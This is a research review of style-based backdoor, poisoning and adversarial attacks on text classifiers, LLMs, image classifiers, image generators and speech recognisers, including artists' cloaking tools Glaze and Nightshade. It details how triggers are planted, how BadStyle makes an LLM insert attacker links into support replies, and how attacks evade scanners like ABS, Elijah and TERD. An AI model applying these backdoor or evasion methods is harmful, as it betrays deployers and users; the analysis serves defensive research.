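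Rewriting a text to have one trait of a register can also introduce the register's other features. You and Lowd say that using a single trait avoids strong ties to a register's typical vocabulary, but in one of their old-fashioned rewrites a director "doth strike the perfect chord". Few people would take that for an ordinary film review, and annotators flagged more than half of the texts with this trait. The slang versions left out the hashtags that made the tweets easy to spot, which seems a more convincing example of removing the conspicuous part of a style.

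The invisibility rates probably understate how many poisoned texts would get past a worker who is only checking sentiment. The annotators had seen examples of poisoned texts and were looking for oddities, on pages where half the texts were poisoned. You and Lowd compare the rates with how often annotators correctly left clean reviews unflagged, but only in a plot.

Repetition helps the defender detect poisoned training data. A poisoning rate of 5% adds about 346 texts, all labelled "positive". If half the clean reviews are positive, about one positive review in eleven is poisoned, and someone who reads 110 positive reviews will see about ten with the same trait. If an inspector misses each one independently at the rate in the table, the chance of missing all ten is about 0.03% for old-fashioned diction, 1% for slang and 52% for plain paraphrase. The assumption of independence favours the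 attacker, because a trait is easier to notice when it recurs. Repetition matters less once the model is in use, because the attacker then needs to submit only one text at a time.

Traits taken from biblical style also succeeded more than 99% of the time on two other collections. For news topics the trait was poetic language about conflict, and for blog posts, where the model guesses the writer's age group, it was archaic wording. However, poisoning 5% of the news collection means planting 5,400 texts, which is a lot. Llama 3 also produced more strongly styled text than the GPT models and Mixtral, and You and Lowd say that those models' subtler texts may require more poison. They showed annotators only Llama 3's rewrites of film reviews, so they did not measure how much less noticeable the subtler texts would have been.

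In another version of AttrBkd, the attacker picks traits that an automatic style-analysis tool seldom finds in the clean data. On news, attacks using frequent exclamations succeeded 98.7% of the time, while those using "making a simple observation" succeeded only 41.7%. News reports contain few exclamations but many simple observations, though the tool may have missed them, since You and Lowd acknowledge that it makes errors.

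### When lost content helps the attack

In the first annotation task, only 17.7% of SynBkd's texts matched their labels, compared with 92.9% of the clean reviews. The SynBkd figure comes from at most 20 texts, so perhaps three or four matched. That sample is too small to give a precise rate but large enough to show that the attack's supposedly clean-label texts often had the wrong label.

The rewriting itself explains much of this. One positive review says that Campanella, a film director, "gets the tone just right". SynBkd's version calls him "just fine" and adds that "it's weird in the middle of a lot of sad". These words give a classifier little evidence for the label "positive", so the odd grammar is the most reliable clue left, which is what the attacker wants. As with speech and images, wrong labels make a trigger easier to learn, so some of SynBkd's 80.6% success rate probably came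 from mislabelled poison.

Selection may have made the labels less accurate, because it favours texts that a clean model doesn't classify as positive, including paraphrases that have lost their praise. If an attacker rewrites about 3,460 positive reviews and keeps the 346 that look least positive, a paraphraser that removes the praise from one review in ten could produce nearly all the poisoned texts. Addsent offers some evidence for this effect. It leaves every original word in place, so it is unlikely to reverse a review's sentiment, yet only 69.2% of its texts matched their labels, probably because selection favoured reviews that were ambiguous from the start.

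The attack didn't need mislabelled texts to succeed. Every text with the short-sentence trait derived from SynBkd matched its label, and the attack still succeeded in 99.8% of cases. Llama 3 received instructions about sentiment as well as style, which probably helps explain why the labels matched.

A matching label is a low standard, though, because a rewrite can keep the sentiment and lose details. One review praises a re-imagining of "Beauty and the Beast" and 1930s horror films. In biblical style, Llama 3 wrote that "the beauty of the tale did shine forth" and added that horror crept in like a thief. The rewrite is still positive, but it no longer refers to the fairy tale or the 1930s.

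Lost content can also inflate success after training, because a negative review that restyling has made positive counts as a success even when the classifier has read it correctly. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, propose a correction. They run the same restyled texts through a poisoned model and an unpoisoned one and report the difference:

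| success rate (poisoned model) − success rate (unpoisoned model) |.

In the syntax attack on film reviews, a poisoned BERT language model gave the attacker's label 98.2% of the time. An unpoisoned one did so 25.5% of the time, so the backdoor accounts for the remaining 72.7 points. On news, the unpoisoned model gave the attacker's label only 6.0% of the time. Film reviews are probably more vulnerable because a paraphrase can flip an opinion by dropping one word, while a sports story usually contains many clues to its topic.

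Shen and colleagues report far higher baselines for StyleBkd. Across three datasets, unpoisoned models gave the attacker's label to between 79% and 91% of restyled texts. When film reviews were rewritten in biblical style, BERT's rate was 80.0% before poisoning and 94.7% after, so the backdoor added only 14.7 points. They offer two explanations. Some rewrites are so unlike the training data that the model misclassifies them without any backdoor; by a perplexity test, this applied to 21.1% of film reviews rewritten as poetry. In other cases restyling changed the correct label, as when a text that should have been negative became "this is the great work of polanski".

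These baselines are hard to reconcile with other results. You and colleagues found that StyleBkd succeeded only 19.1% of the time on the same film-review collection after poisoning. Their set-up was different, but a rate that low is surprising if an unpoisoned model already makes the attacker's error four times in five. The news results are even stranger, because that dataset has four topics and restyling alone would have to push more than 80% of texts into the one the attacker chose. The numbers would be more plausible as the share of restyled texts that the unpoisoned model classified correctly, although Shen and colleagues define them as success rates.

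The correction is sound regardless of what went wrong with those figures, and it would have improved Koffas and colleagues' speech experiments. You and Lowd don't report it for their traits, but their plain paraphrases succeeded only 10.9% of the time even after poisoning, which suggests that Llama 3's negative rewrites seldom read as positive on their own.

### Automatic scores and human readers

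You and Lowd also computed automatic scores for 2,000 text pairs per attack, and some scores sharply contradict the annotators' judgments. The table shows five of the ten attacks.

| Attack | Meaning kept (annotators, 1–5) | Invisibility | ParaScore | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase (Addsent) | 3.27 | 22.1% | 0.939 | 0.818 |
| Fixed grammar (SynBkd) | 2.10 | 37.9% | 0.911 | 0.690 |
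| Biblical style (LLMBkd) | 3.69 | 36.4% | 0.883 | 0.577 |
| Emphasis on 3D visuals (AttrBkd) | 3.32 | 72.1% | 0.898 | 0.560 |
| Conversational tone (AttrBkd) | 4.28 | 76.4% | 0.905 | 0.669 |

The inserted phrase has the best score of all ten attacks on both automatic measures and the worst invisibility rate. It scores well for similarity because it keeps every word of the original, but readers notice it at once. SynBkd beats biblical style on both automatic measures, although annotators thought it kept much less of the meaning.

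Much of the disagreement between ParaScore and the invisibility rate comes from Addsent, the attack that inserts a phrase. The correlation between the two measures is about −0.1 across all ten attacks, but about 0.5 without Addsent. For embedding similarity, leaving out Addsent raises the correlation with the invisibility rate from about −0.3 to about 0.1. ParaScore might therefore be of some use for comparing paraphrases, though nine attacks are too few to be sure.

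Perplexity was no more reliable for the inserted phrase, "I watch this 3D movie." It fell by 123 on average, which would normally suggest that the reviews had become more natural. The phrase consists of common words in a predictable order, so adding it to a short, choppy excerpt can lower perplexity even when the surrounding sentence stops making sense.

### Generative models and ordinary users' styles

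A compromised model that writes text can insert whatever the attacker wants, whereas a compromised classifier can only give a wrong label. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) present one such attack on language models, BadStyle, in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*. In their scenario, the attacker releases a compromised language model, a company uses it to answer support tickets, and the attacker then submits a ticket containing text in the trigger style. The model answers the ticket but adds a link the attacker chose.

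They used the language model LLaMA-3.1 to rewrite texts in six styles: biblical, poetic, Shakespearean, informal, legal and structured (laid out step by step). When 200 news texts were rewritten in the first three styles, LLaMA-3.1's versions had lower perplexity than STRAP's and were more successful as triggers. Structured rewrites of general questions and instructions even had lower perplexity than the originals (10.75 against 19.12).

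Wei and colleagues call the triggers "imperceptible", but they report no test with human readers. One of their examples is a question about databases that contains the phrase "the bond betwixt two or more entities". That phrase may get a high fluency score from a language model, but a support worker would surely notice it. Requests in a legal or structured style are more plausible as ordinary support tickets.

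They planted the backdoor in two ways. First, they hid instructions and examples in the model's configuration, which involves no training and so isn't poisoning. Second, they fine-tuned the model on 500 samples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, with about 100 of them (20%) poisoned. This rate is far above the 1% to 5% in the classifier studies, but an attacker who trains the model personally doesn't have to hide the poisoned samples from anyone.

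Even at 20%, ordinary fine-tuning planted several styles very weakly in LLaMA-3.1. Legal style succeeded 2.0% of the time and structured style 1.5%, while the out-of-place letters "cf" reached 98.5%. In the three other models, legal style reached 58% to 70.5%. Wei and colleagues think the inserted link makes up too little of a long answer for ordinary training to focus on it. When they changed the training to reward the attacker's text more directly on triggered inputs and penalise it on ordinary ones, legal style in LLaMA-3.1 rose to 63.0% and structured style to 94.0%.

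The next table shows results for two models on support tickets, which were not used to plant the backdoors. A false activation here means that a model produced the attacker's link in response to an ordinary ticket. The last row shows an older attack in which ChatGPT rewrites the text in its own style.

| Style | GPT-3.5, hidden instructions: success | False activations | LLaMA-3.1, changed training: success | False activations |
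|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biblical | 89.5% | 7.0% | 100.0% | 2.5% |
| Poetic | 69.0% | 17.0% | 100.0% | 5.5% |
| Shakespearean | 3.0% | 2.0% | 97.5% | 3.5% |
| Informal | 73.0% | 4.5% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Legal | 85.0% | 26.5% | 90.0% | 73.5% |
| Structured | 94.5% | 10.5% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| ChatGPT's rewriting | 28.5% | 20.5% | 54.5% | 15.0% |

Legal style had the most false activations in both models. Customers who want a refund often write formally and refer to terms and dates, so ordinary tickets can resemble legal prose. Biblical style combined high success with few false activations, and hardly anyone writes to a help desk in biblical English. An attacker might prefer legal style because support staff wouldn't find it strange, but its resemblance to ordinary tickets also means that customers set off the backdoor by accident. If an assistant added the same unexplained link to a quarter of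 its replies, the company would probably investigate within a day.

More capable models may distinguish the styles better. With hidden instructions, GPT-4 had no false activations for any of the six styles and succeeded in 59.5% to 91.5% of cases. Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft, had few false activations but succeeded in at most 41% of cases.

Individual fine-tuning results need some caution. In a separate experiment, Wei and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning ten times for each combination of model and trigger. Biblical style in LLaMA-3.1 averaged 68.4% on general instructions, compared with 96.0% for the same attack in their main table. Informal style averaged 49.3%, compared with 90.5% in the main table. The ticket results could vary just as much between runs.

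Of the triggers in these experiments, the ChatGPT rewrites are the closest to plain paraphrase, the attack that You and Lowd's annotators found hardest to spot. With these rewrites as the trigger in DeepSeek-14B, another of the fine-tuned models, the backdoor activated on 98.5% of triggered tickets and 97.5% of ordinary ones.

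## Style triggers and protective cloaks in images

People expect photographs to be edited. Phones adjust colour and contrast by default, and photo apps offer filters that change the look of a whole picture. A change of style that would seem bizarre in a support ticket may therefore seem normal in a photograph.

The simplest image style trigger is a fixed filter of this kind. It applies the same rule to every pixel, and in its basic form the rule is

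(R′, G′, B′) = M · (R, G, B) + b,

where R, G and B are the pixel's red, green and blue values, M is a 3×3 table of weights and b adds a constant to each colour. Edges stay where they were, so a face or a road sign keeps its shape. The attacker's entire recipe is twelve numbers. That makes the trigger easy to apply, but also fairly easy to reconstruct for a defender who thinks of looking for it.

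A learned transformation is harder to write down. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, trained a network to make any picture look as if someone had taken it at sunset. They had 250 sunset photographs but no matched pairs showing the same scene in both kinds of light, so they used CycleGAN, which trains two generators together. One turns ordinary pictures into sunset pictures and the other turns them back. Part of the training penalises whatever the round trip loses:

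L_cyc = ‖G_back(G_sunset(a)) − a‖₁ + ‖G_sunset(G_back(b)) − b‖₁,

averaged over ordinary pictures a and sunset pictures b. If the sunset generator smeared a stop sign into the sky, the other generator couldn't restore it and the penalty would rise. This protects content, though imperfectly, because a generator can also keep the penalty low by hiding the missing detail in faint noise.

In DFST, the attacker trains the model and then publishes it. No annotator inspects the poisoned training pictures, so a noticeable trigger matters only when the attacker later submits a sunset picture to the finished model.

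### Why the model settled for purple

The first models that Cheng and colleagues poisoned didn't really learn the sunset style as a trigger. In one example, a simple filter that tinted pictures purple was enough to set off the backdoor.

The sunset generator changes several features of an image, including the colour cast, the contrast and the glow around bright areas. Every poisoned picture has all of these changes, so any one of them predicts the attacker's label as accurately as the full combination. Training rewards a correct label however the model reaches it, and an overall tint is about the easiest feature for an image classifier to detect. The model can therefore rely on the tint alone, much as the speech models relied on a voice converter's traces.

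The shortcut removes the attacker's advantage from using a complicated trigger, because a defender no longer has to reconstruct the generator and can look for a colour filter that has the same effect. ABS, a scanner that looks for individual neurons with an abnormally strong influence on a model's answer, flagged five of the nine models at this stage.

Cheng and colleagues call their remedy controlled detoxification. In outline, each round has three steps:

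1. They compare the model's internal responses to ordinary pictures and to the sunset versions, and pick out the neurons that react very differently.
2. They train another network to alter ordinary pictures so that they excite those neurons and produce the attacker's label, while staying similar to the originals by SSIM. The altered pictures reveal the shortcut, for instance a purple tint.
3. They add these pictures to the training data *with their correct labels* and retrain.

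The rounds continue until the extra network can't find another shortcut or the attacker runs out of computing time.

A trigger must be rare among correctly labelled samples, and the added pictures make the shortcut common there. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, Cheng and colleagues started with 1,000 sunset pictures, all with the attacker's label. Each round of detoxification added 500 correctly labelled pictures containing the shortcut, 50 from each class. If the shortcut was a purple tint and hardly any clean pictures were purple, the tint would at first predict the attacker's label almost perfectly. After one round, only 1,050 of 1,500 purple pictures, or 70%, would have that label, while the full sunset look would still predict it every time.

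The process can rule out only the shortcuts that the extra network can produce. Cheng and colleagues made that network slightly simpler than the sunset generator, so the final trigger is more complicated than a colour filter but isn't necessarily "sunset". There is some evidence that the process worked as intended. ABS flagged none of the nine models afterwards, and in two road-sign models the attack still succeeded on at least 97% of pictures when the researchers raised or lowered the colour saturation by a fifth.

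Removing the colour altogether would have been a clearer test. Testing the models on real sunset photographs would also help, since they may have learned traces of CycleGAN rather than sunsets. If they did learn sunsets, a road-sign model would misclassify signs at sunset every clear evening.

### Success, accuracy and a weak test of quality

The sunset trigger succeeded on 97.8% to 99.9% of pictures for the seven classifiers of objects and road signs, and on 85.2% and 92.0% for the two face recognisers. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 2.4 and 2.5 points for the face recognisers and by less than a point, if at all, for the others. These figures were measured before detoxification, but Cheng and colleagues report that they fluctuated only slightly during it.

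Their evidence on quality is thinner. They argue from examples that sunset pictures look more natural than the results of older attacks, and they asked no one else to judge. They did test whether the original, unpoisoned models still recognised the altered pictures:

| Pictures | Unaltered | Sunset | Instagram-style filter | Added reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (three models) | 91–93% | 55–61% | 30–35% | 41–51% |
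| Road signs (three models) | 96–97% | 58–88% | 16–42% | 43–47% |
| Faces (two models) | 82–83% | 74–81% | 56–64% | 55–57% |
| Larger photographs (one model) | 91% | 65% | 68% | 67% |

Cheng and colleagues treat the sunset results as a sign of stealth. But they formally define a stealthy attack as one whose altered pictures still look like natural samples of their true class, and a model's accuracy is a poor measure of that. One model recognised only 16% of the filtered road signs, though almost anyone can read a road sign through a photo filter. The test mainly measures how far each change moves a picture from the model's training data. It also used each older attack at its default setting, and a milder filter would presumably have done better.

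A simple filter can work as a trigger. In a separate comparison on six models, a filter trigger succeeded on 93% to 99% of pictures, close to the sunset trigger's 97% to 99.9%. The two differed more after adversarial training, in which a defender trains the model further on slightly perturbed pictures with correct labels. After one form of this training, the filter's success on road signs fell to between 42% and 44%, while the sunset trigger's stayed above 97%. After another, the filter still succeeded on road signs at least 95% of the time, so the gap depends on the defence.

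### Seen but not suspected

Suppose an attacker gives a picture a warm tone by raising every red value by 20 levels out of 255 and lowering every blue value by 20. Another attacker overlays a coarse grid that moves every value up or down by 2. For a 224×224 picture with values scaled from 0 to 1, the warm picture is at an L2 distance of about 25 from the original, and the picture with the grid is at about 3. The largest change to any single value is also ten times as big in the warm picture.

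The picture with warm colors will probably attract less suspicion than the one with the grid. A viewer who notices the warm colors could attribute them to evening light, an old camera or the owner's taste. The grid may be invisible in grass or hair but visible in a clear sky, where a viewer would have no innocent explanation for it.

Pixel distance is at best a guide to whether people can see a change. Their suspicion depends on whether they can explain the change, which varies with the setting. A warm tone is unremarkable in holiday photographs, odd in passport photographs and alarming in medical scans.

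The usual classification of attacks barely accounts for changes that people see and accept. In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues sort 20 attacks by whether the trigger is visible and whether it covers the whole picture. Twelve are invisible and cover the whole picture, seven are visible and local, and only one is visible and covers the whole picture. One of the "invisible" attacks adds a faded reflection, as if the photographer had been standing behind glass. This reflection is invisible only in the sense that people have an explanation for it. The last column of the table above shows results for the same type of trigger, with which every model lost a large share of its accuracy.

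### Style triggers in image generators

A poisoned image generator can produce a picture the attacker chose instead of the one the user asked for. *Gungnir* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* as a trigger in three open image generators. The main task was image-to-image generation, in which the model reworks a picture supplied by the user. When that picture had the trigger style, the model was meant to output one target image.

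These generators are diffusion models, which start from noise, or from a picture with noise added, and remove the noise in steps. The usual way of planting a backdoor failed with a style trigger and damaged the model. A new training target made the backdoor work, but the model then produced the attacker's image whatever the user supplied. Zhang and colleagues trace this to the early steps, when the picture is still mostly noise and its brushwork is hard to make out, so the model treats the noise itself as the trigger. They therefore restricted the backdoor training to the last steps. Including more steps raised the success rate but lowered the quality of the model's ordinary output, rather than that of the triggered sample.

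At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack succeeded 61.5% of the time, compared with 90% to 99.5% for three earlier attacks that used noise patterns, patches or unusual characters. Two scanners for backdoored generators, Elijah and TERD, never detected it, though they detected the earlier noise and patch attacks in at least 98% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues say that their triggered pictures are perceptually indistinguishable from clean ones, but they report no human study. A street scene in swirling blue and yellow brushstrokes also doesn't look like the photograph it came from. A more defensible claim is that such a picture wouldn't surprise anyone at a service for making art. The attack's quality measure is the FID of pictures that the poisoned model makes from ordinary requests, which shows whether the backdoor has damaged the generator but doesn't test either claim.

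The backdoor also activated when users asked in words for a picture in the trigger style. Zhang and colleagues present this as an extra strength, since the attacker needs no special phrase. But *Starry Night* is a famous painting, and people who innocently ask for its style would keep getting the same unrelated image. An attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden would consider these false activations.

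*Parasite* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested the opposite kind of trigger in two of the same generators: a faint image hidden in an ordinary picture by slightly altering the picture's frequency components. The poisoned model output the hidden image 97.6% to 99.5% of the time. On ordinary inputs, poisoned models produced images of similar quality to those from clean models, with an FID of 44.9 to 50.6 against 45.7 to 51.2. Elijah and TERD also failed to detect this attack, so evading those two scanners is not an advantage specific to style triggers.

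The style trigger's advantage is that it looks innocent under close inspection. A *Starry Night* picture contains no hidden image, whereas anyone who has the original of a *Parasite* picture can subtract it and look for the hidden image in what remains. However, no human judges evaluated either attack's trigger pictures, so it is unclear how many people would notice the hidden image without the original.

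### Glaze: a new style for the model only

Artists have used related techniques to protect their work. With about 20 pictures by one artist, a person can further train an existing image generator to imitate that artist's style in under 20 minutes on a home computer. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that alters artworks before the artist posts them. An altered, or "cloaked", picture should look almost the same to people, while the generator's encoder represents it as if it were in another style. A generator trained on cloaked pictures learns the wrong style. This is poisoning in the ordinary sense, although the artist owns the pictures.

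Glaze first makes a private copy of the artwork in a clearly different style, with the same subject and layout. It then looks for a small change δ, the cloak, that minimises

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x, x + δ) − p, 0).

Here x is the artwork, Ω(x, T) is the copy in the target style T, Φ is the encoder, p is the perceptual budget and α sets the penalty for exceeding it. The left-hand term moves the encoder's output for the cloaked artwork towards its output for the restyled copy. Because the copy shows the same scene, the program doesn't waste its budget on changing which objects the encoder detects. Earlier cloaking tools for faces did, and they gave artists little protection even with highly visible changes.

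The right-hand term penalises visible changes to the picture. It is zero as long as the LPIPS distance stays within p, so making the cloak fainter than this budget allows doesn't reduce the penalty, and the program will tend to use the whole budget. LPIPS follows human judgement better than pixel distance does, but it is a network's estimate averaged over the picture, so the same score can mean invisible changes in a thickly painted landscape and obvious swirls in a cartoon with flat colours.

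Shan and colleagues tested several perturbation budgets. Artists compared imitations with the artist's original work and rated how well the cloak had protected it. In a survey of 1,156 artists, each participant also saw three pairs of original and cloaked pictures and said whether they would post the cloaked version on their own website.

| Budget p | Artists who rated the protection successful | Imitations that a CLIP model put in a different genre | Artists willing to post |
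|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no cloak) | 4.6% | 2.4% | |
| 0.03 | | | 94.3% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 96.0% | over 92% |
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 98.2% | |
| 0.2 | 96.1% | 98.5% | over 32.8% |

A cloak budget of 0.05 provides nearly all the protection. Quadrupling it adds less than three points and deters most artists. Shan and colleagues don't report protection at budgets below 0.05, so a fainter cloak might have worked almost as well.

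They think small changes have a large effect because a generator's output is continuous. A slightly misled classifier usually still gives the right label, but a generator that has learned a slightly wrong style draws slightly wrong pictures. An imitation that mixes thick oil brushstrokes into realistic portraits is useless. The ratings reflect this, since the artists counted a poor-quality imitation as successful protection.

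At a budget of 0.2 the texture is clearly visible, yet about a third of the artists would still have posted the picture. Their willingness to post therefore doesn't mean they failed to notice the texture. Many explained that having their style copied would be much worse, and over 80% said they already used watermarks or low-resolution copies online. They had also joined the survey through professional networks where worry about AI imitation was widespread. The survey didn't include clients or buyers, who might be less forgiving.

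### Nightshade: a new subject

Glaze protects an individual artist from someone who trains a model on that artist's pictures. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), from the same laboratory, targets the general-purpose image generators that companies train on pictures from the web. It makes a generator draw the wrong thing in response to an ordinary word, such as a cat when someone asks for a dog. The effect needs no secret trigger, so it isn't a backdoor.

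The objective has the same form as Glaze's, except that the target is a picture of a different subject:

‖F(x + δ) − F(x_a)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x, x + δ) − p, 0),

where F is the generator's encoder, x might be a photograph of a dog and x_a a computer-generated picture of a cat. The budget is 0.07. To a person, the result is a photograph of a dog with a caption about a dog, so it passes a check of the labels. To the encoder it resembles a cat, so in effect the caption is false. Nightshade thus looks like clean-label poisoning to an annotator and works like dirty-label poisoning on the model.

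Poisoning an image generator with Nightshade takes few pictures because the poisoner has to outweigh only the clean pictures for one word and closely related words. Generators train on hundreds of millions of images, but over 92% of the words Shan and colleagues examined each appeared in the captions of less than 0.04% of a popular collection. With 50 Nightshade pictures, the poisoned generators drew the wrong thing 70% to 80% of the time, and with 200, more than 84% of the time. Plainly mismatched pictures and captions took 500 to 1,000 samples to work well, and Glaze's method of computing cloaks, which Shan and colleagues adapted for poisoning, took 800.

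Mismatched captions corrupted a generator's representation of an art style more easily than its representation of an object. Shan and colleagues suggest this is because a style fills the whole picture, while an object occupies only part of it.

The damage can also spread well beyond one word. Poisoning 250 concepts in the generator Stable Diffusion XL with 100 pictures each raised its FID from 15.0 to 39.6, not far short of the 49.4 reported for random noise. However, that took 25,000 poisoned pictures, while the paper's main experiments with this generator used only 100,000 clean ones. Poisoning on that scale would require many artists acting together.

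The Nightshade paper describes its altered images as visually identical to the originals, but its 185 human raters judged the poisoned generators' output and did not compare the altered images with the originals. The closest human evidence is the Glaze survey, where most artists accepted a perturbation budget slightly smaller than Nightshade's.

### Whether the cloaks last

Both tools resisted the countermeasures that their developers tried. For Glaze, Shan and colleagues added noise to cloaked artworks or compressed them before training an imitator, and sometimes cleaned up the imitations afterwards. Artists still judged the protection successful for at least 85.3% of the results. For Nightshade, a filter that looked for mismatches between pictures and captions caught 47% of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. Removing 47% of 300 poisoned pictures leaves about 159,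 which is still enough for the attack to work, and its success rate fell by less than four points.

Later tests of the cloaks have been less favorable. *GLEAN* (2024) reports that a noisy upscaler removed Glaze's changes. The upscaler adds random noise to the cloaked picture to obscure the faint pattern, then uses a diffusion model to rebuild the detail. This may have worked where the Glaze developers' own attempt failed because the upscaler repairs the artwork before training begins. The developers ran their clean-up tools on the finished imitations, after the generator had already learned the wrong style.

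Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which they said was more resistant, and pointed out that such methods reduce image quality. Removing a cloak therefore also involves a trade-off, because noise strong enough to obscure the cloak also obscures fine brushwork, which the diffusion model can then only approximate. *GLEAN* describes another remover, trained on the output of version 2.1, and reports promising results.

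LightShed, a more specialised system, tries to find the cloak itself. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) applied it to pictures treated with Glaze, with Nightshade, or with both in turn. LightShed converts a picture into an internal form that suppresses the subject and amplifies regular faint patterns. From this it produces a score for how likely the picture is to be cloaked and an estimate of the cloak, δ̂, which it subtracts:

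x_clean = x − δ̂.

If the estimate is good, this should reduce quality less than adding noise and rebuilding the picture, because it keeps the artist's own detail.

Removing a cloak is a bigger threat to artists than detecting it. Shan and colleagues point out that artists get what they want if a company detects Nightshade pictures and leaves them out of its training data. But the artists gain nothing from a cloak that the company can remove before training on the picture anyway.

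Glaze and Nightshade are at a disadvantage because they are public. Anyone can download either tool, run it on a thousand pictures and train a remover on the before-and-after pairs. Cheng and colleagues' attacker keeps the sunset generator secret, so a defender has no examples to learn from. Updating Glaze or Nightshade helps only with pictures that artists post or replace afterwards. Copies already downloaded keep the old cloak, and a remover that appears years later will still work on them.

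## Adversarial examples made from restyled media

Unlike a poisoning attacker, who teaches a model to react to a style, someone making an adversarial example cannot change the model. Training has already divided the possible inputs into regions, one for each answer, so the attacker has to move a sample across an existing boundary without changing what a person hears or sees in it.

A trigger style in a poisoning attack has to be rare, because clean samples in the same style weaken its link to the attacker's label. An adversarial example doesn't rely on this link, so a common style works and usually attracts less attention. However, each sample needs its own computation, and a change that makes a model misrecognize one audio clip may not work on the next.

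How far a sample has to move depends on its margin, which for a classifier is

m(x) = score of the correct label − highest score of any other label.

The model errs when the margin m falls below zero. Suppose a recogniser scores a clip of "stop" at 8 for "stop" and 3 for "go", its second choice, so that m is 5. If restyling cuts m to 2, a little added noise may be enough to cause an error. If restyling alone takes m below zero, as guitar effects did for many clips, an untargeted attack succeeds without added noise, because any wrong answer counts. A targeted attack needs one particular wrong answer, which restyling alone seldom produces.

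Attackers combine style and error in three main ways. They can restyle a sample and then add noise, search the restyling tool's settings for a combination that causes the error, or run one optimisation that produces both the style and the error.

### Two attacks on one recogniser

Jin and colleagues tried the first two designs on the same speech recogniser. In their scenario, the attacker runs a service that changes the pitch and rhythm of customers' recordings, such as podcasts or lecture videos. The customer publishes the result, and an automatic subtitling system transcribes it as the attacker wants. Customers don't want to sound like someone else, so the attacks don't change timbre.

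The researchers took 100 clips from VCTK, a collection of English speech by 110 people, and paired each with a style recording by a different speaker. They made the target texts by randomly replacing, inserting or deleting words in the true ones. An attack counted as successful only if the transcript matched the target in every character within 3,000 steps.

Both attacks minimise the same error. The recogniser gives a probability to every character in each short slice of sound, and many arrangements of characters over the slices spell the same text, because people hold sounds for different lengths of time. The error adds up the probabilities of all arrangements π that spell the target t:

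L(x, t) = −log Σ_π Π_i p_i(π_i),

where p_i(π_i) is the probability of the arrangement's character in slice i. L is near zero when the recogniser is almost sure of the target.

The first attack restyles the clip x into z and then looks for noise δ that minimises

L(z + δ, t) + λ‖δ‖², with |δ| < 0.2 |z| at every point in the waveform.

The attack makes the target transcript likely while keeping the noise small, and it limits the noise at each instant to a fifth of the speech signal's magnitude. This limit keeps noise out of the pauses and puts it where loud speech might mask it. It also guarantees a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 14 decibels, measured against the restyled clip.

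The second attack adds no noise. It starts from s, the pitch and rhythm codes of the style recording, and adjusts them to minimise

L(D(c, s), t),

where c is the content code of the original clip and D is the decoder that turns the codes back into speech. Every result is therefore something the decoder can produce, which tends to sound like a voice. Jin and colleagues found no suitable limit on how far s may move. The search simply stops when the transcript matches the target, after an average of 623 steps in successful attacks.

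| Attack | Pitch only | Rhythm only | Both | Average listener rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restyle, then add noise | 68% | 71% | 85% | 2.10 |
| Search the style code | 8% | 76% | 82% | 3.68 |

Adding noise to clips without restyling them succeeded 61% of the time. Restyling both pitch and rhythm first raised this to 85%, a larger gain than chance would plausibly produce with 100 clips. The restyled clips may have started closer to a decision boundary, since the recogniser had trained on ordinary recordings. Jin and colleagues don't report how the recogniser transcribed the restyled clips before they added noise, which would have tested this explanation. The difference between 85% and 82% is only three clips, so it means little.

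The style search did worse than added noise when the target differed from the true text by 10 to 15 characters. It succeeded 71.4% of the time and took 1,316 steps on average, compared with 85.7% and 795 steps for noise. Those percentages equal five and six out of seven, so they may rest on very few clips. For differences of more than 20 characters, the style search did better. Nearly half of its failures were one character away from the target.

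Jin and colleagues leave open why the pitch code is so much less useful than the rhythm code. It is probably in part because the rhythm code carries some of the content, as their test with random codes suggested. Changing the rhythm may therefore change the words. A longer silence before the "sh" can turn "say shop" into "say chop" for a human listener as well, and a recogniser that then writes "chop" is correct. The listeners in the study rated quality and did not write down what they heard, so some of the attack's successes could be clips whose words had really changed.

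### How much of the damage comes from the attack

Eighty people rated the clips on the usual 1-to-5 scale, with four clips for each version of each attack and four for each comparison. Original clips averaged 4.35, and restyled clips with no attack averaged 3.50.

Restyling clips and adding noise lowered listeners' ratings by 2.25 points in total. If restyling is counted first, it accounts for 0.85 points of the drop and noise for 1.40. If noise is counted first, it accounts for roughly 2.2 points and restyling for almost nothing, because noisy clips were rated about equally low whether or not they had been restyled. Noise does more harm either way. The two effects overlap because listeners who are already marking a clip down for noise take off little more for an odd rhythm.

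With the style search, ratings fell by 0.67 points in total, less than they fell from conversion without any attack. The ratings therefore show no further damage from the search itself. Jin and colleagues reach roughly the same conclusion.

An average rating of 3.68 over twelve clips, against 3.50 over four, doesn't show that the attack improves the sound. If clips of the same kind typically differ from their average by 0.4 points, a gap of 0.18 or more would arise by chance in over 40% of comparisons. Having eighty listeners doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because they all judged the same few clips.

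The choice of clips also favours the attack. Jin and colleagues sampled only successful attacks, and the search stops at its first success, so the easiest clips change least. In the pitch-only version, they drew the four rated clips from eight successes. The average of 3.68 also includes clips in which the attack changed only pitch or only rhythm, and those may sound more natural than clips with both replaced. A fair test would compare the same clips before and after the search. Listeners heard four such pairs, but were asked whether the pitch and rhythm matched.

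None of these objections accounts for the gap between 2.10 and 3.68, which is too large to be due to sampling. At a similar success rate, changing the style code damaged the sound far less than adding noise did.

It is less clear how often either attack would work on a real subtitling system. The target was DeepSpeech2, a mid-2010s design, and this copy had a word error rate of 22.1% on the clips Jin and colleagues used to check it. A recogniser that makes so many errors is presumably easy to push into more. Commercial services also don't offer the white-box access that both attacks need, which lets the attacker see the model's internal settings and calculate how each change to the clip affects the error.

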